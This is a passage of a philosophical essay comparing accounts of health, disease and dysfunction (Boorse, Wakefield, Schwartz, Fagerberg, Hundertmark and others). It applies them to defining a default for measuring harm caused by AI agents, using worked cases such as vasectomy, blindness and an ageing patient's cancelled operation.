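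The poisoned digestive system is most closely parallel to the open front door. If we compare Carol with other poisoned people, the damage becomes part of the standard and we don't detect it. The stepwise inaction baseline likewise treats the door the agent has opened as already open, so the agent has no reason to close it. Hausman avoids the problem by going back to an environment without the poison, much as the inaction baseline goes back to a house where the door never opened. Both solutions have trouble with changes that should stay, such as pregnancy for Hausman and the rescued vase for the agent.

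The similarity between an AI baseline and a reference class doesn't extend to causes. An AI baseline is supposed to separate an agent's effects from everything else, so researchers have to predict what would have happened without the agent's action. A reference class contains real organisms that doctors can measure, but comparing a patient with them doesn't show what caused the patient's condition. Ruth's T-score is −2.6 whether her bones thinned with age or a medical agent gave her the wrong drug.

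Kingma's objection is also a smaller problem for a designer than for Boorse, who claims that his definition is free of values. A designer can openly choose a reference class for a purpose, as doctors chose young women in order to prevent fractures, but can't then claim that biology determined the choice. An agent could prescribe bone drugs according to Boorse's definition. It would treat Ruth if its designer chose women in their twenties as the reference class but not if the designer chose women of 75, and nothing in her scan determines which class is right.

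## Accounts of health based on natural selection, harm or values

Ruth's diagnosis depends on which women doctors compare her with. Many philosophers of biology avoid that choice by defining a part's function by its history instead of by comparison with other people. On the selected-effects account, a part's function is what earlier parts of its kind did that led natural selection to favour them. The heart's function, for example, is to pump blood because pumping helped our ancestors survive and reproduce.

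Most parts had several useful effects. Hearts pumped blood, for example, which kept brains supplied with oxygen. Fagerberg (2024), in *A Domino Theory of Disease*, follows the philosophers Karen Neander and Justin Garson in judging a part only by its most immediate useful effect, the one it can produce more or less on its own. A part that can't produce this effect is dysfunctional. If a clot blocks an artery and blood stops circulating, the heart is not dysfunctional, because it can still pump.

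This account easily explains how everyone could have the same disease. Suppose a pollutant scars the lungs of everyone alive. Selection favoured lungs that took in enough oxygen, and pollution today can't change that, so the scarred lungs are dysfunctional. Boorse can also count them as diseased, but only because an environmental agent caused the damage or because he averages over a long period of the species' history. In 2024 Boorse repeated that nothing typical of a species is a disease. For example, about 95% of adults carry the Epstein-Barr virus, and he regards its typical effects as normal even though the virus kills cells as it multiplies.

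Boorse objects that, on the selected-effects account, parts that no longer do any good can still have functions. The C-III gene helps the body produce triglycerides, a type of fat in the blood, and people with one disabled copy have a lower risk of heart disease. If the working gene now harmed people in every environment, Boorse would say it had lost its function, like the eyes of cave fish. On the selected-effects account, it would keep its function, and a disabled copy would be dysfunctional. Only recent evolutionary history counts under Fagerberg's definition, so the gene would eventually lose its function, but perhaps not for many generations.

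### Where selection draws the line

*Defining Dysfunction* (Schwartz, 2007) describes a 70-year-old patient, Mr Smith. An average heart pushes out about 60% of its blood with each beat. Mr Smith's heart pushed out 50% after a heart attack, which is within the normal range. It now pushes out 20%, and fluid is leaking into his lungs. His heart can still pump, so a defender of the selected-effects account has to explain why 20% is a dysfunction and 50% is not.

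One explanation is that selection favoured hearts within a certain range and disfavoured the rest. Schwartz objects that Mr Smith did not inherit his condition, so selection neither favoured nor disfavoured it. Selection also depends only on how well variants reproduce relative to one another. Suppose five inherited variants leave an average of 0.2, 0.5, 1, 2 and 5 offspring. The middle three each do better than some variants and worse than others, so the ranking doesn't show where dysfunction begins. Natural selection sets no standard of performance, as a manufacturer does when it specifies how many pages a minute a printer should produce.

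Schwartz proposes drawing the line between normal function and dysfunction by both how common a level of function is and what its consequences are. Suppose people gradually lose cells in two areas of the brain. In the first area, the 30% of people with the fewest cells have symptoms of Parkinson's disease. In the second, only the lowest 2% do. Schwartz would count the lowest 30% as dysfunctional in the first area and the lowest 2% in the second. A purely statistical cut-off would use the same percentage for both areas.

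The consequences that count for Schwartz are losses in activities that have long been standard for the species, such as seeing or running. Blindness therefore counts even if a blind person lives as long as anyone else and has as many children. A man whose heart pushes out 50% of its blood with each beat, and who wants a higher figure out of vanity, has no dysfunction. These results are plausible, but Schwartz gives no rule for weighing severity against frequency, so two people who agreed on all the facts could still draw the line between normal function and dysfunction in different places.

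### Healthy parts in the wrong environment

A newly hatched gosling becomes attached to the first large moving object it sees. This is usually its mother, but in one of Fagerberg's examples it is a fox. The gosling's imprinting mechanism is not dysfunctional, because it did what natural selection favoured it for doing. Fagerberg calls this case a mismatch between the organism and its environment.

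Fagerberg distinguishes two kinds of mismatch. In a signal failure, such as the gosling's, the part works but responds to a misleading cue. In a fuel failure, the environment lacks something the part needs, as when healthy lungs have no air. A mismatch can also cause lasting dysfunction. If a fish stays out of water long enough to damage its brain, returning it to water ends the mismatch but doesn't repair the brain.

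The selected-effects account can therefore distinguish faults in an organism from faults in its surroundings, which helps doctors decide what to treat. It is less helpful for detecting the effects of an AI agent's actions. If an agent removed the mother goose and the gosling followed a fox, someone inspecting the gosling would find nothing wrong until the fox attacked.

### The domino theory

Fagerberg thinks that a theory that counts every dysfunction as a disease includes too much, such as a single dead cell, a healthy donor's missing kidney, and contraception. On Fagerberg's domino theory, a disease is a dysfunction that causes other parts of the body to fail or to work to no purpose. For instance, a slow heart can starve the brain of oxygen, and an overactive vagus nerve, which helps to regulate the heartbeat, can make a healthy heart beat too slowly.

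Some dysfunctions have few such effects because the part is a spare, like one of two kidneys, or because little else depends on it, like a peacock's tail. In other cases, the body compensates. Surgeons treated a six-year-old boy's epilepsy by removing his right occipital lobe and parts of his temporal lobe, which are involved in recognising faces. Before he was eleven, he had regained almost all his perceptual and cognitive abilities because areas on the left side of his brain had taken over. In Fagerberg's view, he has a dysfunction but not a disease.

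An artificial heart valve might have the same result if it works well enough. Boorse would disagree, as he does about diabetes controlled with insulin, because in his theory health depends on whether each part does its own job.

Fagerberg accepts that the theory makes disease a matter of degree. Huntington's disease, which damages many systems, is at one end of the scale, and deafness is near the other. Unwanted infertility is at most a borderline case, because it has the same limited effects on the body as sterilisation. That classification is consistent but leaves out the distress of someone who wanted children. The theory also has no threshold for how many other parts must fail before a dysfunction becomes a disease.

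### Harmful dysfunction

Wakefield (2014), in *The Biostatistical Theory Versus the Harmful Dysfunction Analysis, Part 1*, adds a value judgement instead of another fact about the body. On his analysis, a condition is a disorder only if it meets two requirements:

- **Dysfunction:** some internal mechanism can't perform the function that selection favoured it for.
- **Harm:** the dysfunction harms the person, by the standards of the person's culture.

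Wakefield's main argument for the second requirement is that doctors regard some people with dysfunctions as healthy. Studies found that kidney donors lived as long as similar people with two kidneys and were as likely to have children. Mary Mallon, a New York cook known as Typhoid Mary, infected many people, several of whom died. Typhoid bacteria were multiplying inside her, but she had no symptoms, and newspapers described her as a healthy carrier. The World Health Organization's classification lists typhoid carriers, and people with HIV but no symptoms, outside its chapters on diseases. Mallon's case also shows that the dysfunction must harm the person who has it, since harming others didn't make her ill.

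One of Wakefield's examples is situs inversus totalis, in which the organs of the chest and abdomen are a mirror image of the usual arrangement. It happens when cilia in the embryo, the tiny moving hairs that set the body's left and right sides, don't work as usual. If nothing else is wrong, the organs work normally. Wakefield concludes that the cilia were dysfunctional but that the person has no disorder.

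Boorse replied in 2024 that doctors constantly diagnose diseases that have not yet done any noticeable harm. In type 1 diabetes, the immune system destroys over 90% of the cells that make insulin before the classic signs appear. Some people with diseased arteries have no symptoms until a fatal heart attack, and no doctor would say they were in perfect health a moment earlier. Boorse also lists five skin conditions that doctors call harmless when they write for patients but classify as diseases. One is the cherry angioma, a tiny red spot that affects only appearance.

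He disputes each counterexample. Situs inversus does not reduce anyone's chances of survival or reproduction, so by his definition it involves no dysfunction. He counts a donor's missing kidney as a disorder, although the other kidney compensates for it. Mallon's death certificate named her years as a typhoid carrier as a contributory cause. The part of the classification that lists carriers also includes missing limbs, so being listed there does not show that someone is healthy.

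In a 2020 article with Jordan Conrad, Wakefield refined the harm requirement so that it concerns the typical effects of a dysfunction in standard circumstances. Early diabetes and a tumour that doctors catch in time can then count as disorders. In *Harm as a necessary component of the concept of medical disorder*, a University at Buffalo online discussion from the same year, the philosopher Neil Feit points out that a risk of harm is not itself harm. He adds that, with this change, many of the harmless dysfunctions Wakefield wanted to exclude may count as disorders.

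The change doesn't help with cherry angiomas, which are harmless in typical cases too. Boorse's argument is stronger there, but his account doesn't match medical usage everywhere either, since he has to call the way the World Health Organization describes HIV without symptoms sloppy.

### The circle between harm and disorder

Wakefield's analysis makes it circular to define harm by reference to health. Suppose a designer says that people are harmed when they fall below normal health, defines normal health as the absence of disorder, and adopts Wakefield's definition of disorder, which requires harm. Nadia has lost a kidney and feels well. To find out whether the loss harmed her, we have to know whether she has a disorder, but that depends on whether the loss harmed her.

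We can write $F$ for "she has a dysfunction", $H$ for "it harms her" and $D$ for "she has a disorder". The two definitions are then

$$D \iff (F \text{ and } H), \qquad H \iff D$$

Nadia has a dysfunction, so $F$ is true. Both definitions then hold whether $H$ and $D$ are both true or both false, so they don't determine whether she has a disorder or has suffered harm. They give a definite answer only for people with no dysfunction, who by these definitions have no disorder and have suffered no harm.

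One possible solution is to say that a dysfunction damages a part, and then ask separately whether it harms the person. Wakefield argues that a person with a diseased part can be completely healthy, just as a person with red blood is not red. Boorse answers that doctors make no such distinction. For example, we say that a person has athlete's foot, even though it affects only the foot.

Even if we accept the distinction, it removes the circularity only if we can define harm to a person without mentioning disorder. We could define such harm as a dysfunction of the whole organism. As Boorse points out, this would make harm purely factual, because combining two value-free concepts can't produce an evaluative one. Wakefield's analysis would then lose the value judgement that distinguishes it. A man who chose a vasectomy would also count as harmed if his inability to reproduce were a dysfunction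 of the whole organism.

The other option, which Wakefield takes, is to judge harm by the standards of the person's culture. This breaks the circle, but we then need to know what harm is before we can identify disorders. A designer who hoped to use health to define harm would still need a definition of harm.

It is safer to define harm in terms of dysfunction, because neither Boorse nor Wakefield defines dysfunction in terms of harm. Whoever took Nadia's kidney would then have harmed her, even though she feels well. Schwartz's way of drawing the line between normal function and dysfunction also avoids circularity, as long as "negative consequences" means the loss of standard activities and not harm.

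### Values and the organism's own norms

Wakefield's analysis is half factual, but some normativists give values a larger role. H. Tristram Engelhardt, an American philosopher and physician, argued for this view in a 1974 essay on masturbation, which many doctors in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries considered a dangerous disease and some treated with surgery. Engelhardt argued that their moral disapproval had shaped the diagnosis. He concluded that people use values whenever they classify a condition as a disease, even if today's values are less obvious to us.

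A naturalist can reply that those doctors were wrong about the facts, since masturbation doesn't cause the damage they attributed to it. Bob Kelly makes a similar point in the University at Buffalo discussion. People have also changed their minds about the shape of the Earth, and nobody infers that its shape depends on values. But this reply works only when there was a factual mistake. Two people can agree on everything a vasectomy does to the body and still disagree about whether the result is a disease.

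Georges Canguilhem, a French philosopher and historian of medicine, thought the values that define health come from the organism itself. *Two Kinds of Biological Normativity* (Veit, 2023) quotes his claim that "There is no objective pathology." In his view, living things seek some conditions, avoid others and repair themselves, so even an organism without consciousness sets its own norms. He also held that an average can't establish what is normal for an individual.

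Canguilhem drew on the neurologist Kurt Goldstein, whose patients coped with their injuries by living in a narrower environment and settling into new routines. On this view, people are sick when they can manage in fewer circumstances than before, and they recover when they establish a new way of living that works for them, even if some abilities never return. This describes rehabilitation well, but it leaves open how much a person can lose and still count as recovered, and someone born with a severe condition has no earlier range of circumstances to compare with.

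Veit argues for keeping both kinds of norm, those that come from selection and those of the organism as an agent, without reducing either to the other. They can conflict. A man who is content after a vasectomy meets his own norms, but his reproductive system fails to do what selection favoured it for.

### Vital goals and abilities

The Swedish philosopher Lennart Nordenfelt defines health as the ability to achieve one's vital goals in standard circumstances, according to the summary in *What Health Is* (Hundertmark, 2026). Vital goals are those a person must achieve to be at least minimally happy, such as having food, a home, some economic security and some intellectual pleasures.

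Hundertmark objects that people can achieve these goals despite poor health if they adapt or get enough help. In a catastrophe, even the healthiest people might not achieve them. Nordenfelt deals with this second problem by letting each society decide which circumstances are standard, but this makes health depend on disputed opinions about how people ought to live. A society that regarded hunger as a normal part of life, for example, might judge people unhealthy if they could work only when well fed.

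Bill Fulford, a British philosopher and psychiatrist, counts an ability as relevant to health if people ordinarily exercise it without thinking. Hundertmark replies that back trouble would then stop being a health problem once the patient got used to it. Sanja Dembić, who works on mental disorder, compares people with what members of their group can generally do. This standard allows for exceptions, but a disease that was widespread and lasting enough would lower it.

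On Hundertmark's own proposal, the Blueprint View, people are completely healthy if they have at least the abilities they would have if all their parts worked as natural selection favoured. A person with a broken leg can't walk but could if the bone were sound, so the fracture impairs health. An introvert may find parties as hard as someone with social anxiety disorder does, but is healthy if all their parts work properly, because no repair would make parties easier.

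This account compares a person with a repaired version of the same person, so it doesn't require choosing a reference class. The standard can also vary between individuals, because selection has favoured different traits in different populations. A part needs more than the ability to perform its function to count as fully functional. For example, a heart that pumps reliably but uses three times the usual energy is not fully functional, because selection would have worked against it.

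However, the proposal also faces Schwartz's problem. To imagine Mr Smith with a repaired heart, we have to decide whether the repaired heart pushes out 50%, 60% or 70% of its blood. If selection only ranks variants against one another, we can't use it to determine which of these is full function.

Hundertmark accepts the unwelcome result that deafness and voluntary sterilisation both impair health on this view. Another is that a depressed person whose parts were all fully functional would be healthy, though he doubts such people exist. To soften the first result, he adds a practical notion of health that considers only the abilities that matter to the person. A man who wanted a vasectomy is healthy in this practical sense, although he still isn't in the theoretical sense. For decisions about treatment, the question then becomes what matters to the patient, which is close to the normativists'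 original position.

### Disability and normal function

Critics who study disability object to using normal function as a guide to how well people live. Cohen's *Introduction to Part I* of the collection *Disability, Health, Law, and Bioethics* summarises the philosopher Elizabeth Barnes's argument that people with disabilities can function well in ways that are not typical of the species. Another contributor, Ani Satz, argues that health care often favours typical ways of doing things, such as walking, over others that work as well or better, such as using a wheelchair.

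Barnes also argues that Boorse's theory has an internal problem. Boorse counts deafness as a clear case of pathology, and pathology is supposed to reduce a person's ability to survive and reproduce. But deafness in itself does not shorten life or reduce fertility, so Boorse has to explain how it can reduce that ability without reducing actual survival or reproduction. He can reply that he judges each part of the body by its typical contribution, which deaf ears don't make. Barnes challenges him to say what that contribution is in a modern society where deaf people live as long as anyone else.

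Barnes allows that many disabilities involve pathology. Disabled people often need medical care, and denying the pathology would make that care harder to get. But she argues that pathology alone doesn't make a life worse. Boorse agrees, so on this point the criticism applies less to him than to anyone who uses his theory to measure well-being. A designer who used it that way would rate a deaf woman with a satisfying job and close friends as worse off than a lonely man with perfect hearing, if the two were otherwise equally healthy.

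### Four test cases

The table compares the accounts by whether four conditions count as diseases, or for Schwartz as dysfunctions. In the first case, pollution has scarred everyone's lungs and left them short of breath. In the second, a person has mirror-image organs and no other abnormality. In the third, a man has had a vasectomy because he wants no more children. In the fourth, a pale-skinned person has moved from northern Europe to the tropics and can't stay outdoors for long without burning. Some verdicts are inferences from the philosophers' definitions, because not all of them discuss all four cases.

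| Account | Scarred lungs in everyone | Mirror-image organs | Chosen vasectomy | Pale skin in the tropics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boorse | Yes, because the cause is environmental | No | Yes | No |
| Selected effects, with every dysfunction a disease | Yes | Yes, if selection favoured the usual arrangement | Yes | No, a mismatch |
| Schwartz | Yes, given the consequences | No | Yes | Unclear |
| Fagerberg | Yes | No | No, or borderline | No, a mismatch |
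| Wakefield | Yes, if the culture regards breathlessness as harm | No | No, if the culture accepts the choice | No |
| Engelhardt | Yes, if people disvalue it | No, unless people disvalue it | No, unless people disvalue it | Depends on people's values |
| Canguilhem | Yes, if people can cope with less | No | Probably not | Possibly |
| Nordenfelt | Yes, if it blocks vital goals | No | No, if having more children is not a vital goal | Depends on which circumstances are standard |
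| Hundertmark | Yes | No | Yes in theory, no in practice | No |

Judging the lungs by natural selection gives the firmest answer. Wakefield's answer could change if people had been short of breath for so long that their culture no longer considered it harmful. A baseline of expected conduct has the same weakness.

The person in the tropics is healthy on both the selection-based accounts and Boorse's. That is right as a judgment of health, but whoever arranged the move may still have made the person worse off. A standard that describes only the body would not detect this until the person's skin burned.

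Vasectomy causes the most disagreement. Suppose a surgeon performs one on a man who asked for it and another, by mistake, on a man who came in for a hernia repair. Their bodies are now alike in every relevant respect, so any account based only on facts about the body must classify them the same way. Boorse calls both conditions pathological, and Fagerberg calls both borderline at most. To explain why only the second man has grounds for complaint, we need to know what each man wanted.

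## Normal functioning as the default in a definition of harm

A standard that describes only the body can't distinguish the man who asked for a vasectomy from the man who got one by mistake. A definition of harm could still use normal functioning only to set the default, and measure the outcome by how well the person's life goes. Beckers and colleagues come close to this in an appendix, where they write that the default for all people "is to be alive and healthy". They don't specify how healthy, and nobody seems to have published a full definition of this kind. The definition worked out here combines conditions H1 and H2 from Beckers and colleagues with Boorse's lower limit of normal function.

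### The definition

Boorse's limit is an efficiency of $\mu - c$, which is a set distance below the average for the reference class. The default is the well-being that usually goes with it:

$$d_N = \mathbb{E}\big[u \mid e = \mu - c\big]$$

Here $u$ is well-being and $e$ is the efficiency of the body part. The average covers people who have that part at the limit and are otherwise healthy. An act harms someone if they end up below $d_N$ and choosing that act over another caused them to be worse off. The amount of harm, as in Beckers and colleagues' formula, is how far they end up below $d_N$ or the alternative outcome, whichever is lower.

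Suppose death has a utility of 0, the best possible life has a utility of 1, and $d_N$ is 0.7 for every part of the body.

The limit has to come from an account like Boorse's, because Wakefield's definition of disorder already mentions harm and would make this definition of harm circular. Boorse treats the distance $c$ as a convention, so the default is partly conventional too. If doctors widened $c$ and $d_N$ fell from 0.7 to 0.65, the harm to a patient at 0.5 would fall from 0.2 to 0.15.

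### Injuries and luxuries

Suppose a surgeon repairing a hernia cuts a nerve, and the patient's leg stays weak. The patient's well-being is 0.5 and would have been 0.9 after a careful operation. Harm is measured from the default of 0.7, so it is 0.7 − 0.5 = 0.2. If Batman keeps his golf clubs instead of giving them to Robin, Robin's well-being is 0.8 instead of 0.85. Batman does him no harm, because 0.8 is still above the default.

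The definition also settles a choice that Beckers and colleagues leave open when a rescuer breaks a drowning woman's arm. They would accept an intact arm as the default, but also drowning, since getting out alive may have been all that mattered to her. With $d_N$, the default doesn't change when someone falls into a river. If the broken arm leaves her at 0.6 and the rescuer could have pulled her out without breaking it, the harm is 0.1. If there was no gentler way, the rescue did no harm, because no alternative was better.

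*The Concept of Harm and the Significance of Normality* (Kahane and Savulescu, 2012) examines the idea behind this default. Most people regard blindness or death in one's twenties as a serious harm, but not the lack of telepathy, of an IQ of 160 or of a 130-year lifespan, although having any of these might improve a life. The counterfactual comparative account can't separate the two groups, but a standard of normal human functioning seems to. *Cognitive Disability, Misfortune, and Justice* (McMahan, 1996) similarly observes that people aren't unfortunate for being unable to walk on walls as flies do, since we compare them with other humans.

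Kahane and Savulescu nevertheless reject biological normality as the basis of the distinction. They argue that evolution is a blind process, so a line based on it has no moral authority, and that a statistical line is arbitrary too. Intellectual disability commonly means an IQ below 70, so a court might execute a murderer with an IQ of 72 and spare one with 69. In their view, statistical normality matters only indirectly. For example, a fair health service may put curing blindness ahead of raising average intelligence because blind people lack opportunities that most others have.

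This argument is about the reason for the default more than its results. A designer could accept the verdicts on the surgeon and the golf clubs but would have to justify them on grounds other than biology. The arbitrary line also matters less for measuring harm than for a court's verdict, because a person at 0.69 has suffered a harm of at most 0.01.

Defining harm without appealing to normality may be hard. The philosopher John Harris tried to define a "harmed condition" this way. *Harris, harmed states, and sexed bodies* objects that whether someone is in such a condition sometimes depends on the normal capacities of their sex. If so, anyone who defines harm by a person's condition has to choose a reference class.

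### Losses above the threshold

*More on the Hybrid Account of Harm* (Unruh, 2024) describes Fanny, an exceptional athlete who takes a drug that greatly reduces her ability but leaves it well above average. If her well-being falls from 0.95 to 0.8, it is still above the threshold of 0.7, so by the threshold definition the drug did not harm her. *The Concept of Harm in Medical Ethics* (Fritzsche and Unruh, 2026) gives a similar case in which a punch slightly weakens someone's excellent eyesight.

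This failure occurs because the threshold is fixed, regardless of a person's initial well-being. By this definition, an agent could reduce Fanny's well-being from 0.95 to 0.7 without harming her, but a further drop to 0.69 would count as harm.

*The harm of medical disorder as harm in the damage sense* (Limbaugh, 2019) offers a related definition, under which people are damaged if they suffer something bad in itself, such as pain, or are disposed to suffer it in situations typical for their reference class. Limbaugh considers a genius whom a stroke reduces to average intelligence. Whether she is damaged depends on whether such a drop would usually lead to bad states. If it wouldn't, Limbaugh suspects that people would stop calling it a disorder. This is a reasonable answer about disorder, which Limbaugh set out to define, but it could miss a harm to this genius, who may no longer be able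 to do her work even if most people would cope well with the drop.

### People already below the threshold

Gita has a chronic illness and a well-being of 0.4, so H1 holds before anyone does anything to her. If a neighbour keeps a set of golf clubs that would have raised her to 0.45, the neighbour harms her by 0.05, even though Batman didn't harm Robin by keeping his. Anyone who could have raised her to 0.7 and didn't has harmed her by 0.3. The default was meant to separate harming people from failing to benefit them, but it doesn't do this for Gita. An agent that tried to minimize harm would have to count every unmet wish of a sick person as harm.

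H2 still prevents some mistakes. Fritzsche and Unruh discuss a man on life support after a major stroke who will probably survive with permanent impairments. If he is at 0.3 and the only alternative is death, continuing treatment doesn't harm him. But for people like him and Gita, H1 adds nothing, and the definition only compares outcomes.

### When functioning and well-being differ

An agent can find $u$ by learning how well this person's life is going, or by estimating well-being from functioning, using the average for people whose bodies work equally well. The estimate requires no information about what the person wants. The table lists well-being after the event, then what it would have been without the event.

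| Case | Actual well-being | Harm | Estimate from functioning | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vasectomy he asked for | 0.85, otherwise 0.8 | 0 | 0.6, otherwise 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Vasectomy by mistake | 0.5, otherwise 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.6, otherwise 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Attacker blinds a woman, who adapts well | 0.8, otherwise 0.9 | 0 | 0.5, otherwise 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Disease makes a great painter colour-blind | 0.3, otherwise 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.69, otherwise 0.8 | 0.01 |

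The estimate gives the two vasectomies the same score, so it counts the wanted one as harm. It also misses nearly all of the painter's loss. Kahane and Savulescu point out that colour blindness is a negligible disadvantage for most people but can be devastating for a painter.

Judging harm by actual well-being gives the right answer for both vasectomies and the painter but the wrong one for the woman the attacker blinded. Kahane and Savulescu note that a blind person who is healthy, wealthy and cheerful is very likely to have a better life overall than many sighted people. It would still be absurd to conclude that the attacker did the woman no harm.

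These failures occur because functioning and well-being can differ and, in the blind woman's case, also because the threshold is fixed. Using actual well-being also reduces the role of biology. The figure of 0.7 still comes from the normal body, but the agent needs a theory of well-being to judge whether someone is above or below it.

### Decline in old age

Edith is 80 and sees poorly because the lenses of her eyes have clouded. Suppose this is typical at her age. Her well-being is 0.55, and an operation would raise it to 0.75. An agent that schedules operations drops her from the list to save money.

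If the reference class is women of Edith's age, the well-being at the lower limit of normal functioning might be 0.5. Edith is above that, so the agent didn't harm her. If the reference class is young adults, the default is 0.7 and the harm is 0.15. But then many 80-year-olds would always be below the default, as Gita is, and almost any refusal to help them would count as harm.

The answer depends on the age of the comparison group, as it did with Ruth's bones. A designer who switches the comparison group to young adults because Edith's sight ought to be better is making the value judgement that the default was supposed to replace.

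### Theft, humiliation and privacy

Many of the harms AI systems cause are not physical. *A Principles-based Ethics Assurance Argument Pattern for AI and Autonomous Systems* (2022) lists invasions of privacy, discrimination and loss of employment as well as physical injury. It also lists addiction, anxiety and trauma, some of which might count as failures of mental functioning.

Suppose an agent publishes a healthy man's private messages and his well-being falls from 0.85 to 0.6. An estimate based on his physical health shows no loss. Comparing his actual well-being with the default of 0.7 gives a harm of 0.1, and it would give no harm if his well-being had fallen only to 0.75. But that default is based on how conditions such as a weak kidney or a stiff knee affect well-being, which has no bearing on how much humiliation a person should have to tolerate.

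A person may be harmed without ever finding out. Limbaugh imagines a friend who bakes cookies as a surprise and sends them with someone who eats them on the way. The intended recipient feels no worse, but the theft plausibly harmed them. Secret surveillance is a more serious case of the same kind. To count it as harm, a designer needs a theory in which well-being can fall without any change in how a person functions or feels.

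### Adding the person's earlier condition

Fanny's case suggests comparing people with their own past. *What it means to suffer harm* defends the view that to suffer harm is to become worse off than before, and admits that this account is the least popular. The account fails for people who were never better off. For example, in a case from Fritzsche and Unruh, Ana gives medication that affects Bob before his birth, and he is born in pain.

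Unruh's *A Hybrid Account of Harm* (2022) therefore combines two tests. People suffer harm if they are worse off than before or if they are badly off, which Unruh takes to mean having negative well-being. The lower limit of normal functioning could replace negative well-being in the second test. The default would then be $d_N$ or the person's earlier well-being, whichever is higher.

| Case | Before | After | Otherwise | Harm if default is 0.7 | Harm if default is earlier condition | Harm if default is the higher of the two |
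|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fanny takes the drug | 0.95 | 0.8 | 0.95 | 0 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Neighbour keeps golf clubs from Gita | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.05 |
| Doctor withholds a cure from Gita | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.3 |
| Ana's medication causes Bob pain | None | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.3 | No default | 0.3 |

The combined default gives the right result for both Fanny and Bob, but it still wrongly counts withholding the golf clubs as harm. Using only Gita's earlier condition as the default corrects that error, but then a doctor who withholds a cure doesn't harm her either. The cases differ because the doctor owes Gita treatment and the neighbour owes her nothing, which can't be determined from her body or her history.

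The repair also requires choosing which earlier time to compare with. Edith has lost nothing compared with herself just before the agent cancelled her operation, but compared with herself at 40, when she was at 0.8, the harm is 0.2. Unruh usually uses the moment just before the change but allows other times where they seem more appropriate.

A past condition doesn't show what caused a change, either. In one of Unruh's examples, Cesar's well-being rises from 0 to 10 and then falls to 1. In one version, a pill produces the rise and the effect partly wears off. In another, the pill causes the fall, and he would have stayed at 10 without it. His history is the same in both, but the pill harms him only in the second version. Unruh says that Cesar suffers harm either way, and leaves the question of whether the pill harmed him to an account of causation.

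In the threshold definition, H2 supplies that account because it depends on how Cesar would have fared without the pill. The earlier condition adds a factual default but can't replace the counterfactual. It doesn't avoid questions of entitlement either. If the police make a thief return a stolen necklace, the thief is worse off than before and worse off than if he had kept it, so both conditions hold.

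### Adding a consent clause

Another repair is to say that an act doesn't harm people who agreed to it. Even an agent that estimates well-being from functioning would then distinguish the two vasectomies. *Harm as negative prudential value* explains why consent might matter. It defines harm as undergoing something that is bad from the person's own point of view. By this definition, a surgeon doesn't harm a patient who accepts an operation for its benefits, but would harm the same patient by operating against their will.

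*Beyond Primum Non Nocere* instead treats consent as one of the conditions that justify an injury. The doctor must also be seeking a proportionate good and have no less injurious way to achieve it. The difference matters when an operation goes wrong. Suppose the hernia patient with the weak leg had known that the surgeon might cut a nerve and had agreed to the risk. If consent removes the harm, the patient has suffered none, but if consent only justifies it, the harm of 0.2 remains. The second view seems right about the nerve, but it also makes the wanted vasectomy a justified harm, and the man who asked for it would probably deny that it was a harm.

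What matters may be what people want, rather than what they consent to. Limbaugh discusses a mother who is left infertile by an infection after she and her partner have decided against more children. She didn't consent to the infection, so the consent clause doesn't apply, but she has lost as little as the man who wanted a vasectomy. Neither of them wants more children. Consent is good evidence of what people want, and a designer who adds the clause for that reason has brought each person's values into the definition.

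When people want a healthy limb amputated, some argue that surgeons must refuse because the amputation would harm the patient. In *Toward a Critical Theory of Harm*, Reynolds objects that this argument relies on suspect ideas of biological and statistical normality. If the definition of harm includes a consent clause, a wanted amputation is no more harmful than a wanted vasectomy. Someone who accepts only the vasectomy needs a further reason, such as doubt about whether the patient's choice is free or a judgement about how much a limb is worth.

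### Restricting the definition to bodily injury

A designer could also define only bodily injury, rather than harm in general. An act injures someone if it causes a part of their body to function worse than it would under some alternative, and below the normal limit. Theft and lost privacy then fall outside the definition, so they aren't counterexamples to it. Gita's golf clubs no longer matter, because they don't affect how any part of her body works. The woman whom the attacker blinded counts as injured however well she adapts.

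Fanny's loss still doesn't count, and neither does Edith's untreated sight if she is compared with other women of 80. Both vasectomies count as injuries. Boorse likewise holds that all surgery produces pathology, "if only a tiny scar". An agent that avoided every injury would therefore never perform surgery, even though most surgery, according to Boorse, replaces greater pathology with lesser.

To allow surgery, the agent has to judge the operation as a whole. Limbaugh distinguishes harm in some respect, such as the surgeon's cut, from harm all things considered. The agent can compare a scar with a burst appendix by their effects on survival. But survival doesn't determine whether losing a little finger is worse than years of mild back pain, so for that comparison the agent needs to know how much each matters to the patient.

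Fulford thinks values are present even in simpler cases. As *Normative preconditions for the assessment of mental disorder* reports, he argues that physical harm looks factual only because nearly everyone agrees that a broken leg is bad. Boorse could reply that a broken leg functions badly whatever anyone thinks of it. Both can be right, because calling the leg damaged requires no value judgment, but calling the damage a harm does. Restricting the definition therefore keeps values out only if the definition is used to identify damage without judging whether it matters.

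The price is a narrow definition. A user whose unsaved work an agent deletes has suffered no injury.

### Defaults from natural selection or a person's goals

The designer could instead base the lower limit on the selected-effects account of function, so that the default wouldn't fall if most people's health got worse. The designer could also set the limit at the well-being of someone who achieves the goals that matter most to them, much as Nordenfelt defines health.

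The first two columns of verdicts below estimate well-being from functioning, while the last uses what the person wants.

| Case | Typical functioning | Natural selection | Person's goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fanny becomes an ordinary athlete | No harm | No harm | Harm, if she lives for sport |
| Neighbour keeps golf clubs from Gita | No harm | No harm | Harm only if golf is central to her life |
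| Wanted vasectomy | Harm | Harm | No harm |
| Agent cancels Edith's operation | No harm by the standard of her age group | Probably harm | Harm, if she wants to see better |
| Agent exposes private messages | No harm | No harm | Harm, if privacy matters to the man |

Defining function by natural selection improves only Edith's result. The function of a lens is to let light through, and that doesn't change with age. But Kahane and Savulescu doubt that living to 70 was natural for humans, given how long hunter-gatherers lived on average, so selection may have set no standard for lenses at 80. The definition also doesn't solve Schwartz's problem of where dysfunction begins, so a designer would still have to choose the level that corresponds to $d_N$.

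A default based on goals gives the most plausible results in the table, including for secret harms. *Harm as negative prudential value* gives the example of a vegan who enjoys a meal without knowing it contains animal products. The meal harms her despite the pleasure because she rejects eating animals. This harm can be explained by her goals, but not by her body or feelings.

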